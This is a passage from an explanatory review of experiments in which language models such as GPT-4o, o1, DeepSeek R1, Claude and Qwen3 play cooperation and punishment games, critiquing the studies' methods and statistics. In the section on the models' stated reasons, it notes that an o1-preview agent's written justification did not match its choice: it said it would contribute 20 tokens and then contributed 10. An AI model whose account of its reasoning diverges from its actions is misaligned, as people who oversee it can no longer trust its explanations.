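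Despite these results, the written reasoning in a public goods game may still drive the model's choice, because working out payoffs may depend on the written steps more than answering a familiar question does. A direct test would edit the chain, for example by replacing the model's own payoffs in steps 2 and 3 with the group's totals, and then let the model write the conclusion. If the model still defected as often, the written comparison would not be driving its choice.

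### Fast and slow decisions in people

The paper takes its title from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, a 2012 article in *Nature* by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. They reported that people who decide quickly contribute more to public goods than people who take their time. Rand and colleagues later explained this with the social heuristics hypothesis: people usually meet again in daily life, so cooperating often benefits them and becomes a habit. Deliberating lets them notice that a one-shot anonymous game is different and that they earn more by keeping the money.

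In two of the 2012 experiments, the researchers told some participants to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. In the laboratory version, the hurried group contributed 15.3 percentage points more. But this comparison left out everyone who missed the time limit, about half of the participants under time pressure. With everyone included, the difference was 8.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.8 to 19).

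*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated the laboratory experiment in 21 laboratories in 12 countries, with 3,596 participants and a preregistered plan. Rand supplied the original materials and helped with the protocol. Each person had 4 dollars and could contribute any part of it. The group size and marginal per-capita return were the same as in GPT-4o's game. The hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the group that had to wait, with a confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. The differences between laboratories were no larger than chance would produce.

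When Bouwmeester and colleagues left out participants who had missed the time limits, as the original study did, the hurried group contributed 10.4 points more than the waiting group. The likely reason is selection. Suppose that half of all people are quick and contribute 60 per cent, the other half are slow and contribute 40 per cent, and time pressure changes nobody's contribution. The hurried and waiting groups then both average 50 per cent. Removing the slow people from the hurried group because they missed the time limit raises its average to 60 per cent, which creates a 10-point gap that time pressure did not cause.

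Including everyone in the analysis could hide a real effect, because about two thirds of the hurried participants took longer than 10 seconds. The instructions still made people decide faster. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, hurried participants took about 12 to 15 seconds on average, compared with 22 to 34 for the others. The result was also close to zero, at −0.64 points, among the 2,304 participants who had understood the game.

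Several meta-analyses combine these experiments with others that promote intuition in different ways, such as giving people a second task at the same time. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) covered 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 17.3 per cent in games where cooperating did not benefit the player, and made no significant difference in games where it could. The second finding fits the title of an earlier paper, Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, deliberation moves people towards whatever serves their interests in the situation, so it should not affect cooperation when cooperating serves those interests.

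*The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) added newer studies, including the 21 replications, and kept participants who had not followed the instructions. Across 82 experiments with 29,315 people, promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in Rand's overall estimate on the same scale. Much of this smaller effect came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. The effect was 1 point without those six experiments and 0.79 points in the preregistered studies alone, and neither result was statistically significant.

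The six emotion experiments had an average effect of about 15 points, but Kvarven and colleagues doubt that this reflects intuition. Participants told to use their heart may take this as a request to be nice, and those told to use their brain may take it as advice to work out what they personally stand to gain.

A broader review, Capraro's *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (2019, revised 2023), concludes that intuition favours self-preservation. People who rely on intuition try to avoid being harmed or harming others, and they dislike having less than others. In Li and Shirado's game, a lone contributor ends with 50 points while the other three have 150 each, so on this account a hurried person might well keep their points.

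### How far the analogy between people and models holds

Li and Shirado compare direct answers to human intuition and chains of thought to human deliberation, although they note that experiments on people have had mixed results. The main problem with this comparison is that the effects differ greatly in size. Fifteen reasoning steps lowered GPT-4o's cooperation by 63 percentage points, whereas the best estimates of deliberation's effect in people are around 1 point, and the largest replication found no effect. GPT-4o's behaviour therefore matches the 2012 theory much better than human behaviour does. That match cannot support the theory as an account of people, and the theory is not good evidence that the same process occurs in the model.

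The two kinds of experiment also gave their players different information. Before deciding, participants in the replication read a worked example explaining that they would lose money by contributing, because they would get back only 1 cent for every 2 they put in, and that the interaction would end after one decision. Even those who had to hurry had therefore read the conclusion of the dominance argument. GPT-4o received only the rules, so it had to work out the loss for itself, and its prompt did not rule out future interaction. Part of the change in its choices under step-by-step reasoning may come from calculating a loss that the human participants already knew about. Adding the worked example to the direct-answer prompt would test this. If GPT-4o then defected without writing any steps, the missing calculation would explain more of the change than a conflict between intuition and deliberation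 would.

A model's direct answer is also a poor equivalent of a person's hurried one. Time pressure limits how long people can think but does not stop them from thinking, and experimenters cannot see how much they do. With a model, experimenters control the number of written steps exactly. But the model was trained on text that includes careful reasoning about similar games, so even an answer without steps may repeat the result of someone else's deliberation. Li and Shirado suggest that preference training gives models a habit of cooperation, much as socialisation does for children. That is plausible, but their experiment used a single trained model and cannot show where the habit came from.

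The emotion experiments may be a closer parallel. If people read a request to use their brain as a hint about which answer the experimenter wants, GPT-4o may treat a request to consider the outcomes in a similar way. The request would then change how the model interprets the task, as well as give it room to calculate.

The social heuristics hypothesis suggests a test for models, because it predicts that deliberation lowers cooperation only when cooperating earns a player less than defecting. In the four-player game, raising the multiplier from 2 to 5 would return 1.25 points to a player for each point they contributed, so contributing would become the dominant action. If a chain of thought lowers cooperation at a multiplier of 2 but not at 5, the model is probably calculating its own payoff. If cooperation falls in both versions, the cause is more likely the wording, format or order of the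 options.

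## Reasoning models compared with their non-reasoning counterparts

GPT-4o contributed less when it had to write out its reasoning, but it is only one chat model. In their second experiment, Li and Shirado compared five models that reason before answering with counterparts that do not. An early version of the paper covered four developers, and the version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, added a fifth, Alibaba, with its Qwen3 model.

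Each model played three single-round cooperation games and three single-round punishment games, 100 times each. Every trial of a game used the same prompt, which contained the rules followed by this sentence: "Everything else, such as preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction, is uncertain."

### Results in the cooperation games

| Model | Dictator: average gift out of 100 | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated in 100 trials | Public goods: contributed in 100 trials |
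| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 | 42.0 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking | 29.7 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48.8 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 41.0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 32.1 | 96 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 50.0 | 100 | 64 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |

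Every reasoning model gave or cooperated less than its counterpart in all three games. If each reasoning model were equally likely to score higher or lower than its counterpart, all five would score lower in a given game only 1 time in 32, so the agreement is fair evidence of a general effect. But the size of the effect varies so much that an average is misleading. In the prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation fell from 79 trials in 100 to 23, but four of the reasoning models cooperated in 16 or fewer, while the fifth, Claude, cooperated in 96.

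Only two of the pairs, Claude and Qwen3, compare the same model with thinking on and off. Claude showed the smallest clear change and Qwen3 the largest. Without thinking, both cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma. With thinking, Claude defected only four times, while Qwen3 never cooperated.

Li and Shirado report Claude's change as statistically significant, but this depends on the test. Their z-test gives a p-value of about 0.04, but it is unreliable when one outcome is this rare. Fisher's exact test, designed for small counts, gives 0.12. The exact test gives 0.06 for Claude's fall from 99 to 93 in the public goods game. Only the decrease in Claude's gifts as dictator is clearly more than chance. The researchers allowed Claude up to 6,144 tokens of thinking, but it may have thought only briefly about such a short prompt.

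DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, V3, defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so its reasoning counterpart, R1, could hardly cooperate less. V3 also kept its points in 77 of 100 public goods games. V3 may have cooperated so little because it reasoned in its visible answers. Li and Shirado let the models reply in free text and used GPT-4o to extract the choice from longer replies. They also acknowledge that non-reasoning models sometimes produce text that looks reasoned. GPT-4o probably did little visible reasoning, since it took 1.85 seconds to respond on average, compared with 25.89 for o1. Li and Shirado have released their data, so anyone can check whether V3's replies contain a payoff calculation.

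Whatever explains V3's results, a non-reasoning model can defect almost every time, and Claude can cooperate almost every time even when it reasons first.

### Why dictator gifts fell less

o1 still gave away 42 per cent of its points on average as dictator. It gave nothing in 16 trials, and the other figures suggest what it did in the rest. If it split the points equally in the remaining 84, the average gift would be 42.0 and the standard deviation 18.3, which are exactly the values in the paper. So o1 almost certainly chose between an even split and nothing, and usually chose the even split. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model kept everything in 84 trials.

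Four of the five reasoning models gave about as much as the average person in Engel's meta-analysis, or more. The fifth, Qwen3 with thinking, gave far less.

Gifts fell by a smaller percentage than cooperation did in four of the five pairs. From GPT-4o to o1, for example, the average gift fell by 15 per cent and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 83 per cent. The exception is the Claude pair, in which gifts fell by 22 per cent and cooperation by 4 to 6 per cent.

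This pattern is hard to explain as a simple loss of concern for others. A player must put more weight on other people's points to give as dictator than to cooperate in this prisoner's dilemma. If reasoning only lowered that weight, dictator giving should disappear before cooperation does. But o1 mostly kept giving as dictator, while its cooperation fell sharply.

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is risky because a player who cooperates may end with nothing while the partner has 300 points. The dictator game doesn't carry this risk, since the dictator knows exactly how the points will be divided. The prompt's remark that the trust level is uncertain could make a reasoning model dwell on the risk in the prisoner's dilemma, but it has little bearing on the dictator game, where the partner makes no decision.

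The games also differ in the answers they allow. R1's gifts averaged 28 points, with a standard deviation of about 4 across trials, but in the other two games it could only give all 100 points or none. For a model that would otherwise give about 30 points, giving none is the closer option. An all-or-nothing choice can therefore turn a moderate drop in generosity into a complete switch from cooperation to defection. Allowing any contribution from 0 to 100, as many experiments with people do, would show how much of the fall in cooperation comes from this restriction.

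o1 does not follow the dominance argument strictly either. In a preliminary test, it contributed somewhat more often when the researchers raised its endowment, although contributing still lost it points.

### Results in the punishment games

The ultimatum column shows the lowest offer each model would accept. The other two columns show how often the model paid to punish a partner who had given it nothing (second-party) or a participant who had taken points from someone else (third-party).

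| Model | Ultimatum: average lowest acceptable offer | Second-party: punished in 100 trials | Third-party: punished in 100 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking | 7.6 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.9 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 20.1 | 92 | 97 |
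| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 22.1 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 27.5 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 21.2 | 57 | 59 |

In every pair, the reasoning model punished less in the second-party punishment game. In the other two games, the OpenAI, Google and Qwen reasoning models punished less than their counterparts, and the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished more. Li and Shirado write in the abstract that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement, which overstates these results. In the body, they more cautiously suggest that the effect on punishment may depend on how each developer implements reasoning. They also call o1's lower punishment significant in all three games, although the p-value for the ultimatum game is 0.083.

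GPT-4o, the most discussed of the non-reasoning models, punished inconsistently. It punished in 98 of 100 trials as a bystander but in only 13 when its own partner had failed to return a gift, although punishing meant giving up the same number of points in both games. The games differed in who was harmed and also in the offense, since the bystander saw a player take points, which is arguably worse than not giving them. The results therefore don't show which difference explains the gap.

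R1's behaviour is the clearest problem for Li and Shirado's conclusion that reasoning models favour individual rationality. Like a self-interested player, R1 never cooperated in the two dilemmas. But it paid to punish a stranger's theft in all 100 trials, and it would have rejected an ultimatum offer of about 20 points, although a self-interested player would accept any offer above zero. R1 could be following a rule that forbids taking from others but does not require giving to them. It could also be trying to deter future offences, since its prompt left open whether the players would meet again.

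That experiment had no human participants, so there is no baseline for judging whether punishing in 59 per cent of trials is high or low. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5, DeepSeek V3 and two reasoning models, R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. A player watched someone divide 30 points with a partner and could pay between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price rose, while the models switched almost completely to punishment once the division moved from 15:15 to 16:14.

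The two reasoning models responded more to the price of punishing than the other two, which made their behavior closer to people's. So when a reasoning model punishes less, it may be punishing less excessively rather than abandoning a norm that people uphold. Liu and colleagues asked players to report their emotions before choosing, which raised punishment, so their rates are not directly comparable with Li and Shirado's. But Liu and colleagues varied the price, while Li and Shirado tested only one.

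### The order of the options

As in the chain-of-thought experiment, the choice to cooperate or to punish was always labelled Option A. Many language models favour an option because of its position or letter, and Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future work.

The order of the options could account for much of the measured cooperation and punishment. Across the four games with two options, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 trials, Claude without thinking in 388 and Qwen3 without thinking in 360. A model that cooperates and punishes would produce these results, but so would one that usually picks the first option. The three models are probably generous to some degree, because they gave 41 to 50 points in the dictator game, which has no options to order. How often they would cooperate with the order reversed is unknown.

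GPT-4o's results are harder to attribute to a preference for Option A, since it chose that option in only 13 second-party trials. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, tested the same model in a prisoner's dilemma and swapped the order of the options, running each version of the prompt 100 times. GPT-4o chose the second option in about 72 per cent of runs when it answered directly and in 71 per cent when it reasoned first. Their prompts told the model what each player cared about, so its preference may have differed in Li and Shirado's game. If it favoured the second option there too, listing cooperation first made GPT-4o look less cooperative than it is.

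Option order may bias two models from the same developer differently. Herr and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured the first option. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns that a fixed order shifts each model's score by a different amount, and that asking the model to reason step by step does not remove this shift. The order could therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

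Other evidence suggests that order has less influence on a reasoning model when the payoffs favour one option. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six recent models play a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Each game came in 12 versions that differed only in the letters used for the actions and the order in which they appeared. When Google's Gemma 4 answered immediately, it chose the first action in 78 per cent of replies. With reasoning on, order mattered mainly in games whose payoffs gave a model no reason to prefer either action. Nvidia's Nemotron was an exception, choosing the first action in 95.5 per cent of its replies in one of the two roles even with reasoning.

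In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs favour one option for a self-interested player. The reasoning models also chose differently in different games. For example, R1 always chose Option B in the dilemmas and Option A as a bystander. The reasoning models' low cooperation rates are therefore more trustworthy than the high rates of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude and Qwen3 without reasoning. Qwen3 with thinking defects in this dilemma, but it is less certain that thinking turned a committed cooperator into a defector.

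### What 100 samples of one prompt can show

A model has a fixed probability of cooperating under a given prompt and settings, and a hundred trials are enough to estimate it well. Qwen3 with thinking cooperated in none of its hundred trials, so its true probability was very likely below 4 per cent. In contrast, o1 contributed in 20, so its true probability was probably between 13 and 29 per cent. Sampling error does not explain the differences of 70 points or more between paired models.

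The estimate applies only to that prompt, however. Someone who wants to know how often a model cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas generally has to consider how the rate changes with the wording. With m wordings and n trials of each, the standard error of the average rate is

√(σ²/m + v/(mn))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rate between wordings, and v is the average variance of a single choice within a wording. More trials reduce only the second term. Suppose a model cooperates half the time on average, but σ is 20 percentage points. One wording with 100 trials then gives a standard error of 20.5 points, and even a million trials would leave it at 20. If the researcher instead spent the same 100 trials on 20 wordings, with five trials each, it would be 6.4 points.

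Li and Shirado used one wording per game, so σ cannot be estimated from their data. Foster's results suggest that it can be large. In one role, Gemma 4 with reasoning on answered 72 versions of the prompt 40 times each. It gave the same answer all 40 times to 65 of them, so repeating most versions added almost no information. In the game with symmetric payoffs, it chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the versions, so the model chose each action 50 per cent of the time overall. With only one order, the rate would have been either 100 per cent or zero, which an experimenter might have mistaken for a firm preference.

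*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology research, says that repeated answers from one model are not independent the way answers from different people are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on independent units such as distinct prompts. By that standard, each figure in Li and Shirado's tables has a sample size of one.

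The comparison between paired models is less sensitive to prompt wording than the individual figures are, because both models received the same prompt. Wording that raises cooperation equally in both doesn't change the difference between them. But the wording may affect one model more than the other, which is quite possible here. The options in the prisoner's dilemma were to "give" points to a partner or to "keep" them "for yourself". A model that answers immediately may react to those words, whereas one that calculates payoffs may ignore them. Under neutral wording, the first model might cooperate less and the gap might shrink.

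The sentence about uncertainty could have a similar effect, since a reasoning model has more opportunity to work out its implications. Foster's prompts, by contrast, describe the choice as a one-time decision and rule out meeting the other player again. Running the dilemmas with each wording would show how each model interprets the uncertainty.

Li and Shirado defend the generality of their findings mainly by noting that cooperation fell across five model families and three games. This reasonably supports the direction of the effect, but not its size. They used only English, as in the human experiments they adapted, and accept that the findings may not hold in other languages or cultures.

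### Whether the pairs differ only in reasoning

For the three pairs of separately released models, Li and Shirado argue that explicit reasoning is the most important difference, because the releases were close together. But GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 in December, and seven months is enough time for OpenAI to change other parts of the training. Its public documentation does not make clear how much else changed.

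de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, concede this point about their own comparison of older non-reasoning models with newer reasoning ones. They list training data, training on human feedback, scale and safety tuning among the other differences. Their comparison runs from Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.6 and from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, so the problem is larger there, but it is the same kind of problem.

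The Claude and Qwen3 pairs avoid this problem because their weights are fixed, but their results disagree. In the prisoner's dilemma, deliberation removed all of Qwen3's cooperation and almost none of Claude's. Both models played the same game with the same wording, so training must account for the difference in some way, but pairs like these cannot show which part of the training is responsible.

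de Melo and colleagues also included a game that helps with interpreting the low cooperation rates. In their harmony game, cooperating earns a player more than defecting whatever the partner does, so self-interest and the common good coincide. The newer reasoning models cooperated almost every time, and the older models did so less reliably. Reasoning models that defect in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore have no general aversion to cooperating, and may be better than chat models at finding the action that pays.

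## Reasoning models in groups that play repeatedly

A model that reasons ahead might contribute more in a repeated game, because defecting can lead the others to contribute less later. Li and Shirado's third experiment used repeated games and put GPT-4o and o1 in the same groups.

### GPT-4o and o1 in mixed groups

The groups had four players and covered every mix, from four copies of GPT-4o to four copies of o1. Each group played the public goods game for ten rounds, and each player received 100 new points every round. The researchers ran each mix 100 times. After each round, a model learned what it had earned and how many of the others had contributed, but not which ones. It could therefore respond to a defector only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurt the cooperators. The prompts did not give the number of rounds, so the models could not reason backwards from a known last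 round.

Groups of four GPT-4o players cooperated at a high rate throughout. Groups of four o1 players cooperated about 20 per cent of the time, as o1 had in the one-shot game, and this rate hardly changed between rounds. Li and Shirado report average total payoffs of 3,932 points for the GPT-4o groups and 740 for the o1 groups.

From the arithmetic, these totals appear to be each group's gain above its endowments, though Li and Shirado do not state this. They cannot include the endowments, because four players who never contribute keep 4,000 points over ten rounds at 100 points each per round, and no group can earn less. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so the largest possible gain is also 4,000 points. On this reading, the GPT-4o groups contributed in about 98 per cent of decisions and the o1 groups in 18.5 per cent, which agrees with the cooperation Li and Shirado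 describe. With the endowments included, the totals are 7,932 and 4,740, so the GPT-4o groups ended with 67 per cent more points, not five times as many.

Players seem to have reacted to one another, if the reported margins of 22 and 38 points are standard errors, as they are in the paper's graphs. The totals would then have a standard deviation between runs of about 220 points for GPT-4o and 380 for o1, while independent choices at the same average rates would give about 80 and 250. Some o1 groups must therefore have cooperated considerably more than others, even though the average stayed flat.

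In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. Every player receives the same share of the pool, so the difference comes entirely from the points each player keeps. The table below gives expected earnings for a single round, assuming each model contributes as often as it did in the one-shot game (96 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 20 per cent for o1).

| Group | Each GPT-4o player | Each o1 player | Group average |
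| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 GPT-4o | 196 | – | 196 |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 158 | 234 | 177 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 196 | 158 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82 | 158 | 139 |
| 4 o1 | – | 120 | 120 |

Replacing one GPT-4o player with o1 always raises that seat's earnings by 38 points and lowers each other player's by 38. Four people each choosing a model to play for them would therefore face the same dilemma as the players. Each would earn more with o1 whatever the others chose, but if all four chose o1, they would earn 120 points each instead of 196.

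The actual groups started close to these estimates. The evenly mixed group opened with 57.5 per cent cooperation, compared with the 58 per cent that the one-shot rates imply. GPT-4o's contributions then fell over the rounds, and they fell faster in groups with more o1 players. o1 contributed slightly more when it played with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset this decline, and cooperation in the evenly mixed group ended below 50 per cent. As GPT-4o contributed less, o1 had less to gain from keeping its own points.

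Li and Shirado compare o1's small increase in cooperation to people joining a bandwagon. It could also be a self-interested response to partners who cooperate only while others do. de Melo and colleagues found that in repeated play, newer reasoning models gave more weight to a partner's strategy than older non-reasoning models did, and that this influence grew during the game. If o1 was also responding to its partners' strategies, its response was weak. Li and Shirado's experiment used only two models, both from OpenAI, and did not include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated in almost every one-shot game even with thinking on.

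### Groups with and without sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared four chat models with five versions or settings of OpenAI's reasoning models in their 15-round public goods game. Each run had seven copies of the same model. In each round, an agent first chose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions, then contributed up to 20 tokens to a pool that only its group's members shared.

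When all seven agents are in one group, an agent loses 15.4 tokens by contributing everything. A free-rider loses more than that, 18 tokens, if each of the other six members spends one token on punishing it. Without sanctions, each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

Both payoffs include 20 extra tokens for the sanctioning stage. In the paper's formula, only members of the sanctioning group receive these tokens, which would make joining it worth 20 tokens by itself. But the sample data shown to the agents also credit 20 tokens to a member of the other group, and an o1-preview agent noted that free-riders there earned 40 tokens a round. Joining the sanctioning group therefore did not bring an automatic 20-token advantage.

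The rules also let an agent profit from being alone in a group. Because the program divides the pool by the number of members, a lone agent gets back 1.6 tokens for each token it contributes. If it contributes everything, it earns 52 tokens, as much as each agent earns under full cooperation. When all seven agents are free-riding in one group, any one of them can raise its payoff from 40 to 52 by moving to the empty group, as an o1-preview agent worked out in round 14. Universal free-riding in a single group is therefore not a Nash equilibrium under the rules in the prompt, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe it as one.

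Agents saw their own choices and written reasons from the previous five rounds, along with anonymous data on everyone else. The program shuffled the agents' numbers every round, so no agent could build a relationship with a particular partner. The prompts set no goal but asked every agent to write its reasoning before its decision, so the chat models also deliberated in writing.

The design follows a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which 84 people played 30 rounds in populations of 12. The share choosing the sanctioning group rose from 37 per cent in the first round to 93 per cent in the last. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results met all the preregistered replication criteria in five laboratories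 and were weaker in Oxford and Warsaw. The human experiments avoided the loophole because anyone alone in a group received 40 tokens and had no decision to make.

### What the models contributed

In the table below, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer, and a high contribution means 15 or more. The figures for models average all 15 rounds, while those for people come from the last round. The replication row averages the results from the seven laboratories.

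| Players | Average contribution | Free-riding, % of decisions | High contributions, % of decisions | Chose sanctioning group, % | Average payoff per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, 2006 | 19.3 with sanctions, 3.2 without | – | – | 92.9 | 51.4 with, 41.9 without |
| People, replication | 16.6 with sanctions, 2.3 without | – | – | 85.2 | 47.3 with, 41.4 without |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 76.6 | 98.5 | 45.7 |
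| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 53.0 | 97.5 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 | 83.4 | 58.9 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 92.2 | 99.6 | 46.8 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0 | 42.9 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 10.7 | 100 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5 | 65.7 | 70.5 | 37.0 |

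Each chat model contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models, and none of the chat models ever free-rode. The chat models included GPT-4o, which cooperated in only about a third of one-shot games when Li and Shirado made it reason step by step, and DeepSeek V3, which had contributed in only 23 of 100 one-shot trials. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason for the different results, but written deliberation does not make these models free-ride in every public goods game.

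Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the best chat models match or exceed the average human contribution, which they give as 18.3 tokens, but that figure covers only people in the sanctioning group. Across everyone in the replication, last-round contributions averaged between 14 and 15 tokens, close to those of DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini. Llama's average of 18.7 is therefore well above a typical human result, while o1-mini's is well below it.

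The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. In the 2006 experiment, people spent 1.66 tokens on punishment for every token they spent on rewards. Every model spent more on rewards than on punishment, and the chat models' punishment-to-reward ratios ranged from 0 to 0.5. Rewards only move tokens between members, but each token spent on punishment destroys four, including the one spent. Without punishment, the average payoff in this game would be 40 + 0.6c, where c is the average contribution.

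This formula helps explain why o3-mini at high effort contributed the most of the reasoning models but earned the least. Its contributions should have produced 47.5 tokens a round, but it earned 37, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Under the rules, only punishment can account for the missing 10.6 tokens, which would take about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round. By the same calculation, GPT-4o mini lost about 7.5 tokens to punishment and GPT-4o lost almost none. Low earnings therefore do not always mean low cooperation. GPT-4o mini, a chat model, earned less than o1-preview and low-effort o3-mini, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that chat models consistently earned more.

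### Whether the reasoning models became free-riders

The paper's title says that reasoning language models become free-riders, which fits o1-mini but not o3-mini at medium effort. o1-mini free-rode in 69 per cent of its decisions over five runs, while o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode and always chose the sanctioning group. At low effort, o3-mini free-rode in 7 per cent of decisions. At both settings, o3-mini mostly contributed about half of its endowment each round, less than the chat models gave.

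o3-mini was the only model in the experiment tested at different levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, the opposite of what we would expect if more deliberation led to free-riding. But contributions at high effort were divided, with 66 per cent classed as high and 30 per cent as free-riding. More effort appears to have made o3-mini less likely to split its tokens evenly, moving some decisions towards full cooperation and others towards defection.

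Because of the cost, the researchers ran o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview only once each. A run contains 105 contribution decisions, but they are not independent because all seven agents see and respond to the same history. One early punishment could change the rest of the run. For comparing models, each run is therefore closer to a single observation than to 105.

Single runs may also have affected how the researchers classified the models' behaviour over time. They describe all four chat models as increasingly cooperative, o1-mini as increasingly defecting, and o3-mini at low and medium effort as unchanging. They call only o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort unstable. Averaging five runs smooths out swings that remain visible in one run, so these two may have looked more stable with more runs.

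In the run quoted in the paper, one o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in round one and contributed 10 tokens, but punishment by other members left it with a payoff of about −11. It then moved to the other group, contributed nothing and explained in later rounds that this had worked better. People had a similar incentive at first, because members of the sanctioning group earned less than the others in the first round in all seven replication laboratories. Their earnings overtook those of the other group after a few rounds, or after about ten in Valencia, and most people had joined the sanctioning group by the end. o1-mini mostly stayed out of it, so it had little chance to benefit if cooperation improved.

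Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 and o1-mini with different parameters. Llama contributed at least 86 per cent of its endowment every time, while o1-mini contributed less than half. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, o1-mini's free-riding rose to 90 per cent of its decisions, although the model then lost less on each token it contributed. The researchers again ran each condition only once, so that increase could be due to chance.

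The researchers also rewrote the game as a community project, with members who invest in it. o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent, while Llama's contributions barely changed. The researchers see the fact that o1-mini still contributed much less than Llama as evidence that their findings do not depend on wording. But the fall in free-riding is large, and the new prompt also suggested considering the community's success. The result is stronger evidence of a lasting difference between the two models than of a fixed rate of free-riding for either.

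### The reasons the models gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' written reasons into 15 categories, allowing more than one for each decision. They then compared models by how their behaviour had changed over time, not by whether they were reasoning models. For contribution decisions, the largest differences were between the cooperative group, which consisted of the four chat models, and the defecting one, which was o1-mini alone:

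| Reason for the contribution | Cooperative models, % of decisions | o1-mini, % of decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5 | 28.1 |
| Following a Nash equilibrium | 3.6 | 35.9 |
| Benefiting from others' contributions | 0.1 | 28.3 |
| Any economic reason | 86.4 | 92.0 |

Both groups usually gave economic reasons (last row). Llama, for instance, said that contributing 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong for a single round without sanctions, because Llama gets back less than a quarter of what it contributes. It could be right if a contribution brings rewards, prevents punishment or persuades others to contribute later, and Llama mentioned some of these effects too. Part of the chat models' cooperation may therefore come from overlooking the cost of contributing rather than caring about the group.

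The models also gave different reasons for choosing a group. o1-mini's reasons included avoiding risk in 37 per cent of these decisions and avoiding complexity in 27 per cent, compared with 6 per cent and less than 1 per cent for the cooperative models. The uncertainty of sanctions may have influenced its choices, as well as the incentive to free-ride.

The models' stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused their choices, because the researchers grouped the models by how they played, and a model that contributes will tend to give reasons for contributing. For the OpenAI reasoning models, the researchers classified the justification in the final answer, not the hidden chain of thought. That justification did not always match the choice. In one late round, an o1-preview agent explained why it would contribute all 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

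### How much of the past a model can see

Agents in the sanctions experiment saw five rounds of history, and those in Li and Shirado's saw at most ten. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still cooperate when they see much more. They had seven open models play the prisoner's dilemma, public goods game, traveller's dilemma and trust game in groups of two or three copies. The visible history ranged from 0 to 80 rounds, and games could last up to 500 rounds. They told the models to maximise their long-term rewards and said that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. At that probability, even self-interested players have good reason to cooperate with partners who cooperate in return.

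Cooperation rates in the public goods game, as percentages, were:

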